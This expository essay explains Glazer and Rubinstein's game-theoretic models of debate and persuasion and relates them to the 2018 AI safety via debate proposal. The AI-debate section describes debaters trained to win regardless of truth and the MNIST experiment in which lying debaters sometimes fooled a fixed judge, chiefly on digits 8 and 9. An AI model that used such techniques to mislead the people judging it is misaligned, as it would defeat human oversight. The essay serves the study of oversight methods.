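# Glazer and Rubinstein's models of debate and persuasion, and what they imply for judging AI debate

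## Background: learning from experts who want to win

Many decision-makers, such as an employer interviewing a job applicant or a court hearing two lawyers, know less than the people advising them. The advisers know the facts but want a particular decision whatever the facts are, and the decision-maker has time to take in only part of what they could show. Economists treat this as a problem of persuasion, and one branch of their work looks for the rules that would let the decision-maker decide correctly as often as possible.

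Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, economists at Tel Aviv University, wrote two papers in this branch. *Debates and Decisions* (Games and Economic Behavior, 2001) studies which rules of debate most often lead an uninformed listener to the right decision when two informed people argue for opposite ones. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Econometrica, 2004) studies what the listener should do when there is only one informed person and the listener can check only one fact. Neither paper discusses AI, but in 2018 three researchers at OpenAI proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human, who faces much the same problem as Glazer and Rubinstein's listener.

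### The judge's problem

One example in the 2004 paper is a job application. A worker describes his performance in two earlier jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if his record is good enough, but has time to interview just one of the two former employers. For simplicity, suppose that each job went either well or badly, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that the employer wants only someone who did well in both.

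The employer is the judge (Glazer and Rubinstein say "listener"), the uninformed person who decides. The applicant is the speaker, who knows his record and wants the job regardless of it. Two informed people who want opposite decisions are debaters. The applicant's performance in each job is an aspect, one of the separate facts on which the right decision depends. A state is a full list of the aspects' values, such as "good in the first job, bad in the second". The applicant's own account is mere assertion, since he can claim anything. The former employer's account is hard evidence, which the applicant cannot fake.

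A mechanism specifies who may say what, what the judge checks, and how he decides. The persuasion rule is the part that links arguments and evidence to a decision. In one mechanism, the applicant picks a former employer, and the judge calls that person and hires the applicant if the reference is good. In another, the applicant describes both of his former jobs, and the judge calls one of the two employers at random. The judge hires him if he claimed that both jobs went well and that employer confirms his claim about the job there.

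Each mechanism uses up one phone call, but they differ in their mistakes, the states in which the judge ends up with the wrong decision. Under the first, an applicant with one good job and one bad one always gets hired, which makes two mistakes in four states. Under the second, the same applicant claims two good jobs and gets away with it half the time. A wrong decision with probability one half counts as half a mistake, so the total is one. (Hiring nobody would also make only one mistake, which gives some idea of how little a single phone call is worth here.)

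A rule can steer the speaker only if he expects the judge to follow it. Commitment means that the judge announces the rule in advance and sticks to it even when tempted to depart from it. Suppose the employer has promised to hire anyone whose chosen reference is good, and then hears a good reference. Three of the four states would have produced one, but both jobs went well in only one of them. The chance that he should hire is therefore one in three, so the employer would rather break his promise. A rule is credible if the judge would still want to follow it after working out what the speaker's behaviour reveals, so this rule is not credible. Glazer and Rubinstein note that commitment can also come from outside the model, for instance from a wish to protect a reputation.

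### What the choice of evidence reveals

If the employer picks the referee, a good reference leaves an even chance that the applicant's other job also went well. If the applicant picks, that chance falls to one in three, even if the referee says exactly the same words. A judge who ignores who chose the referee, and counts only what the evidence itself shows, is giving the evidence a literal reading.

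A judge who has time to hear everything benefits greatly from considering what the speaker chose to say or leave out. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) traces the argument to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981. A seller may disclose or withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The seller of the best product discloses, so buyers take silence to mean that a product is not the best. The seller of the next best product then has reason to disclose too, and so on until only the seller of the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing.

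This no longer holds if the seller can reveal only a fixed number of facts. In that case, which Milgrom also considered, the seller picks the most favourable ones. Buyers can allow for the selection, but they still lack the information in the facts left out. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues, a sender has many true "anecdotes" and may pass on one. Even a small difference between the sender's and receiver's preferences can lead the sender to choose an extreme one. The receiver corrects for the slant and is not misled on average, but extreme anecdotes are a noisy guide to the truth, so she decides less accurately. Under some distributions, she does better listening to someone with few anecdotes than to an expert with many. The sender in this model cares partly about the truth, so this is a milder case than a speaker who only wants to win.

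One response is to restrict the expert's choice of what to disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied an informed party who can verifiably disclose some but not all of what he knows, and showed that rules limiting his discretion can make the disclosure more informative. Glazer and Rubinstein describe this as the work closest in spirit to their 2001 paper and give an easy-to-follow interpretation of it.

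Suppose an investor thinks a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Three auditors have each written a report on whether it is sound, and each report is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The company's manager has read all three and wants the investor to believe that the company is sound. He may show the investor one report, which he cannot forge. If no rule determines which report he shows, he can pick any favourable one, so the investor learns only that at least one of the three was favourable. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 for a sound company and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 for an unsound one. The investor's belief that the company is sound should therefore rise to 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.488), or about 67%, rather than the 80% that would be correct if only one report had been written.

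Now suppose the investor ranks the reports in advance and tells the manager the order. If the manager shows report 3, the investor infers that reports 1 and 2 were unfavourable. The probability of that pattern is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a sound company and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for an unsound one, so her belief that the company is sound falls to 20%.

| What the manager shows | Belief that the company is sound, no ranking | Belief, reports ranked in advance |
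|---|---|---|
| Report 1, favourable | 67% | 80% |
| Report 2, favourable | 67% | 50% |
| Report 3, favourable | 67% | 20% |
| No favourable report | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A favourable report has made the investor more pessimistic than she was at the start. She is right to be, because the manager does best by showing the first favourable report on the list, so his showing report 3 means that reports 1 and 2 were unfavourable. Her pessimism doesn't reflect any fault in the third auditor, and any other order would have worked as well. The investor also doesn't need to commit to anything in advance, because these are the beliefs she ought to hold given how the manager behaves.

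The ranking helps the investor moderately. In Glazer and Rubinstein's account, the aim is to reduce the average probability that the listener assigns to the false answer. Here that probability is 33.5% when the manager freely chooses which report to show, and 27.3% with the ranking. It would fall to 16.9% if the investor saw all three reports. If she named one report in advance and insisted on it, it would be 32%, so the manager's freedom to choose leaves her slightly worse off than no choice at all. But if she only has to say yes or no, the ranking is no better than naming one report, and she is wrong 20% of the time either way. Glazer and Rubinstein's judges do have to say yes or no, so it is not obvious from this example that treating equally good evidence unequally could help them.

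### Who writes the rules

Much of the economics of persuasion studies design by the persuader rather than the listener. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender design the information. In their example, a prosecutor faces a rational judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

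An investigation that always uncovered the truth would get the prosecutor a conviction rate of 30%. He can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. When the judge sees this result, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. So she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation doesn't benefit her, because she is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, just as she would be if she acquitted everybody.

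In Glazer and Rubinstein's models, the speaker already knows the facts and cannot arrange for a less precise test of them. He can only choose what to claim or show, under a procedure the judge designs. The power to commit has moved from the sender to the receiver. Other arrangements are possible. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), the sender cannot commit and picks a true statement after learning the facts. In Gao and Luo's *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (2023), the receiver commits to her responses before several senders design the information. The 2018 proposal for AI debate resembles Glazer and Rubinstein's models in this respect, since the people who train the systems also set the terms on which the systems argue.

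### AI debate

A common way to train an AI system is to have people judge which of its answers or actions are good. This breaks down when the task is too complicated for people to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to help people judge. Two agents receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge, who may be much less capable than either agent, then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

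The agents are free to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope that honesty wins rests on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, the next statement has to deal with the passport. The judge sees only the one path that two strong opponents chose through the full tree of arguments and replies.

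Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. This judge can check one agent's answer to problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify. If two agents debate for polynomially many turns and both play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue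 until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

That judge has limited computing power, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's judge can reason perfectly well but sees too few facts. The paper's one machine-learning experiment is closer to the second situation. AI systems in 2018 could not yet hold a useful debate in words, so the experiment instead used debaters who had information that the judge lacked. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the revealed pixels.

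| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change story | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the paper's headline rise, from 59.4% to 88.9%, comes from an easier question. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, but when both debaters had named a digit, it chose only between those two. The middle column keeps the ten-way choice, and there the improvement is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. On the other hand, the experiment favored the liar, who won an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

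This judge took the evidence literally, treating each pixel as randomly chosen even though a debater who wanted to win had picked it. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then left it fixed, because training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could not refute a claim that the digit was an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have white.

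Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, in which two debaters argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice falsely claims that a pixel is green, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, Irving and colleagues count that as an admission that she told the truth. The investor draws the same inference when the manager skips the first two reports. For debates in words, they suggest only a brief instruction to the judge, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Later work, including *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), treats the judge's rule as something to optimise.

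## Two debaters and two arguments: the 2001 model

Glazer and Rubinstein introduce their 2001 model with a question they put to students at Tel Aviv University. You are in a public debate, arguing that the level of education has recently risen in most of the world's capitals. Your opponent presents indisputable evidence that it has fallen in Bangkok. You have equally solid evidence that it has risen in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but you have time to present the evidence for only one. Which city would make the strongest reply?

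Half of the 38 students who answered chose Manila. Another 62 students got the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, and 78% of them chose Brussels. In *Economics and Language*, Rubinstein (2000) also reports that 24 students who had to choose an opening argument, with no opponent to answer, spread their choices much more evenly.

| Task | Manila | Brussels | Mexico City | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
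| Reply to Bangkok | 50% | 21% | 19% | 11% |
| Reply to Amsterdam | 3% | 78% | 15% | 5% |
| Opening argument | 21% | 33% | 21% | 25% |

The students may have assumed that education follows similar trends in neighbouring cities. To guard against this, Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 other students to imagine a debate over which of two television channels is better. An expert had written one report for each weekday. The opponent cited Tuesday's report, and the students could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favoured their channel. About 69% chose Wednesday's.

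These are small groups from one university, and the paper says that more experiments are needed to establish the pattern. Rubinstein's *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps* (2012) gives similar results from a survey of about 600 students, 51% of whom chose Manila. With Amsterdam in the question, 71% chose Brussels. (The chapter also warns readers that a researcher who reports his own surveys is trying to persuade them, and can choose which results to show.)

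### Five aspects, two arguments

The model is set up so that no argument is inherently better evidence than another. There are five aspects, and each favours either debater 1 or debater 2 with equal probability, independently of the rest. This gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. The right decision is to side with the debater favoured by at least three aspects.

A debater makes an argument by proving that a particular aspect favours him. He cannot lie or bring up an aspect that favours his opponent. If the judge could hear three arguments, he would never make a mistake, because he could ask debater 1 for three favourable aspects and side with him only if he produced them. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore allow only two arguments in total. One debater may make both, each may make one at the same time, or debater 1 may make one and debater 2 then reply.

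The aim is to find the procedure and persuasion rule that lead to the fewest mistakes. All mistakes count equally, whether the judge overrules a majority of three or of five.

### One speaker

Suppose only debater 1 speaks. The obvious rule is to side with him if he can show any two favourable aspects. He never loses when he should win, but he wrongly wins in all ten states where exactly two aspects favour him, so the rule makes ten mistakes.

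The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with three favourable aspects must have two in the same group, so he can still always win. A debater with only two now wins in just four of the ten states, where he has 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. If he shows 2 and 4, he loses, because a debater with a pair from the same group would have shown that instead, so the judge can infer that these two are all he has.

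No one-speaker rule makes fewer than four mistakes. Each pair that the judge accepts causes one mistake, in the state where the speaker has only that pair. A rule that accepts five or more pairs is therefore already worse. If it accepts four or fewer, some aspect appears in at most one accepted pair. Call it aspect 1, and suppose the pair is {1, 2}. Now take any two of the aspects 3, 4 and 5. If the judge accepts them, he makes a mistake when the speaker has only those two. If he doesn't, he makes a mistake when the speaker has those two and aspect 1. There are three ways to choose the two aspects, which gives three mistakes, and {1, 2} adds a fourth. (If aspect 1 appears in no accepted pair, the same reasoning gives six.)

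The advantage of grouping seems to grow with the number of aspects. Chevaleyre and Maudet studied larger versions of the one-speaker problem in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*. With 21 aspects and three arguments, the rule "show me any three" was barely better than tossing a coin, because almost every speaker could find three. When they divided the aspects into seven groups of three and required a complete group, the error rate was 21%. They left turn-taking debates for later work.

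### Two speakers

When both debaters speak at once, Glazer and Rubinstein find that any rule makes at least five mistakes. Their rule arranges the aspects in a circle, and debater 2 wins if his argument is next to debater 1's. Suppose debater 1 has only aspects 1 and 2. Aspect 5 would beat aspect 1 and aspect 3 would beat aspect 2. Debater 2 has both, but he has to guess which one he will need, so each side wins half the time. The same thing happens in ten states, each counting as half a mistake, for a total of five.

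Debater 2 doesn't have to guess if he speaks second. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, describes the advantage of taking turns as making it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" his opponent. The best sequential rules make three mistakes, and this is one of them:

| Debater 1 argues | Debater 2 wins only if he replies with | So debater 1 can win if he has |
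|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

When aspects 2, 4 and 5 favour debater 1, he should win. If he opens with 2, debater 2 replies with 3 and wins. If he opens with 5, debater 2 replies with 1 and wins. But if he opens with 4, the only replies that win are 2 and 5, and both of those aspects favour debater 1. Debater 2 can show aspect 1 or 3, which do favour him, but he still loses. If aspect 5 had favoured debater 2 instead, debater 2 could have answered every opening.

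Opening with 4 thus amounts to claiming 2, 4 and 5, and debater 2 can refute the claim with a single aspect. But there are ten ways to have exactly three favourable aspects, and only five openings. With two of the openings in the table, debater 1 therefore claims only two aspects, which covers more of these ten states but lets him win with just those two. He wrongly wins when he has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4. He also wrongly loses when he has 1, 3 and 5, because debater 2 can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4.

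The same reasoning shows that no rule can make fewer than three mistakes. If debater 1 claimed only the aspect he opened with, he could win with that aspect alone, which would cause at least five mistakes. A claim to two aspects causes one mistake and covers three of the ten states where he has exactly three aspects. A claim to three aspects causes no mistakes but covers only one of those states. So a rule with no two-aspect claims covers at most five of the ten states and makes at least five mistakes. A rule with one two-aspect claim covers at most seven and makes at least four mistakes, including the one the claim causes. A rule with two can cover nine and make only three mistakes. With three or more, the claims alone cause at least three mistakes.

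Glazer and Rubinstein's figure of five mistakes for simultaneous debates is slightly too high. Suppose the debaters speak at once and the judge uses the table above, except that 2, 3 and 4 now all beat 5 and 1 no longer does. He then makes 4.5 mistakes. He is certain to be wrong when debater 1 has only 1 and 2, only 3 and 4, or 1, 4 and 5, and he is wrong half the time when debater 1 has only 1 and 3, only 2 and 3, or 1, 3 and 5. The error in the published proof is to count a state that the wrong debater is certain to win as one and a half mistakes instead of one. With this corrected, simultaneous debates still produce at least four mistakes, so taking turns is still best. Letting the judge decide who speaks second after hearing the first argument doesn't help either, since the minimum is again three mistakes.

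### The debate consistency principle

It seems reasonable to expect that if one argument beats another, it does so regardless of which came first. Glazer and Rubinstein call a version of this the debate consistency principle. Under this principle, if x wins when y is the reply to it, then y cannot win when x is the reply.

Aspects 1 and 3 in the table violate the principle because neither is a good answer to the other. If debater 1 argues 1 and debater 2 replies with 3, debater 1 wins, and debater 1 also wins if the two aspects are swapped. The same is true of 1 and 4, and of 3 and 5.

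Every optimal sequential rule has such a pair, as counting the good replies shows. A claim to two aspects leaves debater 2 one good reply, and a claim to three leaves him two. An optimal rule has either two claims of the first kind and three of the second, which gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 good replies, or three of the first and two of the second, which gives seven. Five aspects form ten pairs, and each good reply covers only one pair, so there are at least two pairs in which neither aspect answers the other.

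In a later note, Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, state the principle more strictly, so that exactly one of any two arguments must answer the other. Aspects 4 and 5 violate this version in the opposite way, because each beats the other. (Rubinstein writes that every optimal rule contains a pair like this, but that is not so. In one counterexample, 2 answers 1, 3 and 4 answer 2, 1 answers 3, 5 answers 4, and 2 and 3 answer 5. This rule also makes three mistakes, and no two aspects in it beat each other.)

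### Is it a fallacy?

Glazer and Rubinstein argue that a listener who finds Manila more persuasive than Cairo may be drawing a conclusion from the speaker's choice, rather than mistakenly treating Manila as better evidence about the world's capitals. They connect this with the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how people mean more than they say. For example, if a driver says he is out of petrol and a local replies that there is a garage around the corner, the driver will assume that the garage sells petrol.

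Grice derived such inferences from the assumption that people in a conversation are cooperating. That assumption fails in a debate, where the speaker may be trying to manipulate the listener. Glazer and Rubinstein instead treat the conventions of debate as if someone had designed them to help the listener decide correctly, given how little he can take in. Under such a convention, a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo concedes Manila, since he would have used Manila if he could.

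Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a disagreement about a band. Michael says the band is good and praises the musician on the far left. You can reply that the musician next to him was terrible, or that the fourth musician from the left was terrible. About 66% of students thought the first reply would be more persuasive. The second suggests that you had nothing bad to say about the musicians in between.

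The model shows that this kind of inference can be sound. Read literally, the evidence in a sequential debate is always one aspect for each side, so everything the judge learns about who has the majority comes from the debaters' choices. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the judge only needs to notice that debater 2 would have raised aspect 2 if he could, and doesn't need to think that aspect 3 is a weaker argument than aspect 2.

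But this defence works only if debater 2 knows which reply the judge expects, so it depends on a shared convention. If both debaters picked at random among their favourable aspects, an exchange of 1 and 3 would leave the chances even. In the Bangkok survey, half of the students did not choose Manila, so a judge who treated their replies as concessions would often have been wrong. The surveys suggest that people only partly share such a convention.

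The surveys also don't show that people follow the optimal rules. *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps* describes a more direct test of the one-speaker rule. An exam has three questions on one page and two on another, and a student who wants to show above-average knowledge may answer any two. Under the optimal rule, two correct answers from the same page should be more convincing than one from each. Of 1,300 respondents, 28% agreed, 19% thought the opposite, and more than half saw no difference. This is weak evidence that people's intuitions follow the optimal rule, and Rubinstein says the result can equally be taken as evidence against it.

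### Would the judge keep to the rule?

So far the judge has followed a rule fixed in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein also ask whether he would still want to follow it after hearing the debate, and for the rule in the table, he would.

Suppose debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered argument that his opponent cannot answer or, if there is none, with the lowest-numbered aspect in his favour. Debater 2 gives his lowest-numbered good reply or, if he has none, his lowest-numbered favourable aspect. The judge knows both strategies. If he hears aspect 1 and then aspect 2, he can infer that debater 1 had no unanswerable opening. Five states are consistent with this exchange, and debater 1 has a majority in only one of them, so the judge should side with debater 2, as the rule requires. If he hears aspect 1 and then aspect 3, he can infer that aspect 2 favours debater 1. Aspects 4 and 5 could each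 favour either debater, and debater 1 has a majority in three of the four possible states. If he hears aspect 1 and then aspect 4, he can be certain that debater 1 has a majority.

Glazer and Rubinstein check several such exchanges and say that the same holds for the rest. A few exchanges, such as 3 followed by 5, should never occur. If one does, the judge may hold any belief compatible with the arguments, and Glazer and Rubinstein choose one that supports the rule. The rule is therefore credible, and the judge does not need to be able to commit to it in advance.

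The judge does need everyone to expect this rule, because other patterns of behaviour are just as stable. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, debater 1 opens with the first aspect that favours him. Debater 2 replies with the next aspect that favours debater 2, or with the first such aspect if none comes later. The judge treats every skipped aspect as a concession and sides with whoever seems to have more aspects in his favour, or with debater 1 if they are level. The judge makes seven mistakes under this pattern, which is close to how people seem to think about Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

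The judge can pick the wrong side here even though all the judge's inferences are correct. When debater 1 has only aspects 1 and 2, he opens with 1 and his opponent replies with 3. The judge concludes that aspect 2 favours debater 1, counts two aspects against one, and picks debater 1. Debater 1 wins whenever he has aspect 1, even if he has nothing else. The judge and both debaters are responding sensibly to each other, so nothing within the debate would lead them to the better rule.

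### Rules that people can state

Nobody debates according to the table above. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest this is because real rules have to be easy to put into words. For the five cities, the obvious distinction is between the Far East (Bangkok and Manila) and everywhere else. If the judge can refer only to these two groups, the best sequential rule is that debater 2 must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another one outside the Far East.

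This rule also makes seven mistakes. Debater 1 wrongly wins if he has only Bangkok and Manila, because debater 2 has no Far Eastern city to answer with. Debater 1 wrongly loses in the six states where he has one Far Eastern city and two of the other three, because whichever city he names, debater 2 has a reply from the same group.

Glazer and Rubinstein also try other vocabularies. If the aspects are arranged in a line and debaters can describe them only as neighbours or non-neighbours, the minimum number of mistakes is five. If debaters can say only that one aspect ranks above or below another, the minimum is ten.

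The limit on language can reverse the ranking of procedures. The best one-speaker rule needs only two groups, so it works with the Far Eastern distinction and still makes four mistakes, while taking turns makes seven. In comments printed in Rubinstein's book, the logician Johan van Benthem had trouble drawing a definite conclusion about the cities because the lesson seemed to depend on the rules of debate. His criticism is fair, because the model shows that the strength of a reply can reasonably depend on the argument it answers but gives no general reason to let a second debater speak.

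### Debates without mistakes

The three remaining mistakes in the best sequential debate come from the limits on what debaters may say. Glazer and Rubinstein describe two ways to eliminate these mistakes.

One is to let debater 1 show an aspect that goes against him. This gives him ten opening moves instead of five, one for each way of having exactly three favourable aspects. With the aspects arranged in a circle, debater 2 must answer a favourable aspect with one of the next two, and a conceded aspect with the one before it or one of the two after it. Debater 1 then has a winning opening exactly when at least three aspects favour him. When those aspects are 1, 3 and 5, the state in which he lost under the table, he can win by conceding aspect 4, because debater 2 must then answer with 3, 5 or 1, which all favour debater 1.

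The other is to let him make claims that he doesn't prove. Debater 1 names three aspects and says that they are all in his favour. Debater 2 wins only if he proves that one of them is not. If debater 1 has at least three favourable aspects, he can name three of them, and his opponent has nothing to show. If he has two or fewer, any list of three must contain a false claim, and debater 2 knows which one it is and has every reason to expose it. One proof is enough because a single false claim defeats the whole list, and the judge doesn't have to find it himself. (In the 2004 model there is no opponent to do this, so the judge has to choose what to check.)

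This debate always leads to the right decision and requires at most one proof, where the others allow two. But the judge must also listen to a list of three claims. That matters if the limit is on how much information he can process, as the 2001 paper stresses, but less if it reflects the cost of evidence, such as bringing witnesses to court, which the later note also mentions. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that allowing only proven arguments is restrictive. They keep the restriction to study how arguments relate to counterarguments, and in this variant debater 1 never has to prove anything.

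## One speaker and one check: the 2004 model

In the 2004 model, the speaker can say anything, whereas nobody can lie in the 2001 model because every argument is a proof. The 2004 speaker has no opponent to expose a false claim, and the judge can check only one aspect himself.

Most of the paper deals with the case with two aspects. The judge wants to accept the speaker's request only in some states, the deserving ones. After hearing the speaker, he can accept or reject the request immediately, or check one aspect, possibly chosen at random, and decide based on what he finds.

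The judge can punish a liar only by rejecting him. An undeserving speaker would be rejected anyway if he told the truth, so he has nothing to lose by lying.

### The L-principle

Glazer and Rubinstein begin with a limit on how well any rule can do. It applies to a deserving state and two undeserving states that each differ from it in a different aspect. In the job example, these are the applicant who did well in both jobs, the one who did well only in the first and the one who did well only in the second. On a grid with one aspect along each side, the three states form an L. The L-principle is that, under any mechanism, the probabilities of a mistake in these three states add up to at least one.

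To see why, suppose the applicant with two good jobs says whatever gives him the best chance. Rejecting him is a mistake. If the employer hires him without calling anyone, either of the other two applicants could have got the job by saying the same thing. If the employer calls the first referee and then hires him, the applicant who did well only in the first job could have said the same thing and got the same reference. If the employer calls the second referee and then hires him, the same is true of the applicant who did well only in the second job. So however the employer's random choice turns out, there is a mistake in at least one of the three states. The undeserving applicants may have a better chance if they say something else, but that can only add to the mistakes.

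The job problem therefore requires at least one mistake, and no rule does better than calling a referee at random. In larger problems, one can look for Ls that share no states. Each requires at least one mistake, so a rule that makes exactly as many mistakes as there are such Ls must be optimal.

### A threshold of two-thirds

Now suppose the applicant's performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, with all pairs of scores equally likely. He deserves the new job if his scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what he says can call the first referee and hire him if his score in that job is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant choose the referee, with the same threshold, is no better.

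The best rule is to let the applicant choose which score the employer checks, and to hire him if that score is at least 2/3. The employer then makes a mistake with probability 1/6, made up of three cases with probability 1/18 each. He rejects deserving applicants with two middling scores, such as 0.6 and 0.5. He also hires undeserving applicants with a high score in the first job and a low one in the second, such as 0.8 and 0.1, or the reverse.

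The L-principle shows that no rule does better. If an applicant has scores of 0.6 and 0.5, taking 1/3 off either score makes him undeserving, so the original pair of scores and the two reduced pairs form an L. The same is true of every deserving applicant whom the rule rejects. These Ls do not overlap, so any mechanism must make mistakes in them with a total probability of at least 1/18. Two similar families of Ls, built around the two kinds of undeserving applicant, each add 1/18.

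The threshold can also be derived from the applicant's choice of which score to offer. He will offer his higher score. If that is 0.6, the other score could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and the chance that it is at least 0.4 is one in three. A literal reading would allow the other score to be anything up to 1 and put the chance at 60%. If the higher score is t, the correct chance that the other is at least 1 − t is (2t − 1)/t, which reaches one half when t is 2/3.

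### When to check at random

Under a fixed rule, the speaker can work out which aspect the judge will check, so the judge learns nothing from his claims about the others. If the judge chooses the aspect at random, the speaker risks being caught in a lie about any of them.

Suppose there are three yes-or-no aspects, all eight states are equally likely, and the judge should accept if at least two aspects favour the speaker. The judge asks the speaker to name two favourable aspects, checks one of them at random and accepts if it is favourable. A speaker with only one favourable aspect can name it together with an unfavourable one and be accepted half the time. There are three such states, so the expected number of mistakes, summed over the eight states, is 1.5.

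This is the minimum. Each of the three states with exactly two favourable aspects forms an L with two of the states that have only one. A mistake in a state with one favourable aspect counts towards two Ls, so the three Ls require at least 1.5 mistakes. A fixed rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least two. The judge can keep to two by accepting anyone who shows that aspect 1 or aspect 2 is favourable.

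The gain from random checks can be larger. A lawyer says that the testimonies of two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if they do. Each witness has given one of I possible testimonies, all equally likely, and the judge has time to investigate one witness. Learning one testimony does not by itself help him, because the chance that the other differs is the same whatever he learns. Suppose the lawyer must report both testimonies and the judge then investigates a witness at random. If the testimonies are the same, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge fails to catch this half the time. The testimonies are the same in I states, so the judge makes I/2 mistakes.

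The best fixed rule makes I − 1 mistakes. The judge can choose one testimony, say testimony 1, and release the suspect if the lawyer can point to a witness who said anything else. The judge is then wrong whenever both witnesses gave the same testimony, unless it was testimony 1. A fixed rule that also correctly rejected the lawyer when both witnesses gave testimony 2 would, by the L-principle, have to reject him when one gave testimony 1 and the other testimony 2. This would remove one mistake but add two, because either witness could be the one who gave testimony 1.

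If the speaker instead claims that two values match, random checks are much less useful. Only I states are deserving, and in each of the other I(I − 1) the speaker would get away with a lie half the time. A listener who rejects everyone makes I mistakes. When there are more than two possible values, the states contain I separate Ls, so no rule makes fewer.

| Possible values of each aspect | "They differ": random check | "They differ": best fixed rule | "They match": random check | "They match": reject everyone |
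|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 45 | 10 |

### Finding the best rule

With two aspects and finitely many states, the L-principle is enough to find the best rule. The task is to choose a mistake probability for each state so that the three probabilities in every L add up to at least one and the average is as low as possible. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some mechanism always achieves the solution.

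Their construction treats each state's mistake probability as an upper limit. When the speaker claims to be in a deserving state, the judge looks at all the undeserving states with the same value of aspect 1 as the claimed state, and checks aspect 1 with a probability no higher than the smallest limit among them. He treats aspect 2 in the same way. A liar can pass only if the judge checks the aspect the liar told the truth about, so he never passes more often than his state's limit. Because the limits in each L add up to at least one, the judge can check often enough to keep an honest speaker's risk of rejection within its limit too.

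The judge never needs to randomise with anything but a fair coin. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that the programme always has a solution in which every mistake probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. After a claim that would justify acceptance, the judge therefore has four options: reject, check a particular aspect, toss a coin to decide which aspect to check, or toss a coin to decide whether to check a particular aspect or reject. The last option is sometimes necessary, even though it turns away some honest, deserving speakers at random. Glazer and Rubinstein, who had conjectured that the judge would never need it, give an example with 56 states in which every optimal rule makes a random mistake of this kind.

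With two aspects, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If the probability of a deserving state is δ, rejecting everyone gives an error of δ, and checking one aspect at random gives an error of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3. The error is exactly 1/3 when the speaker claims that the two aspects have the same value and there are three possible values.

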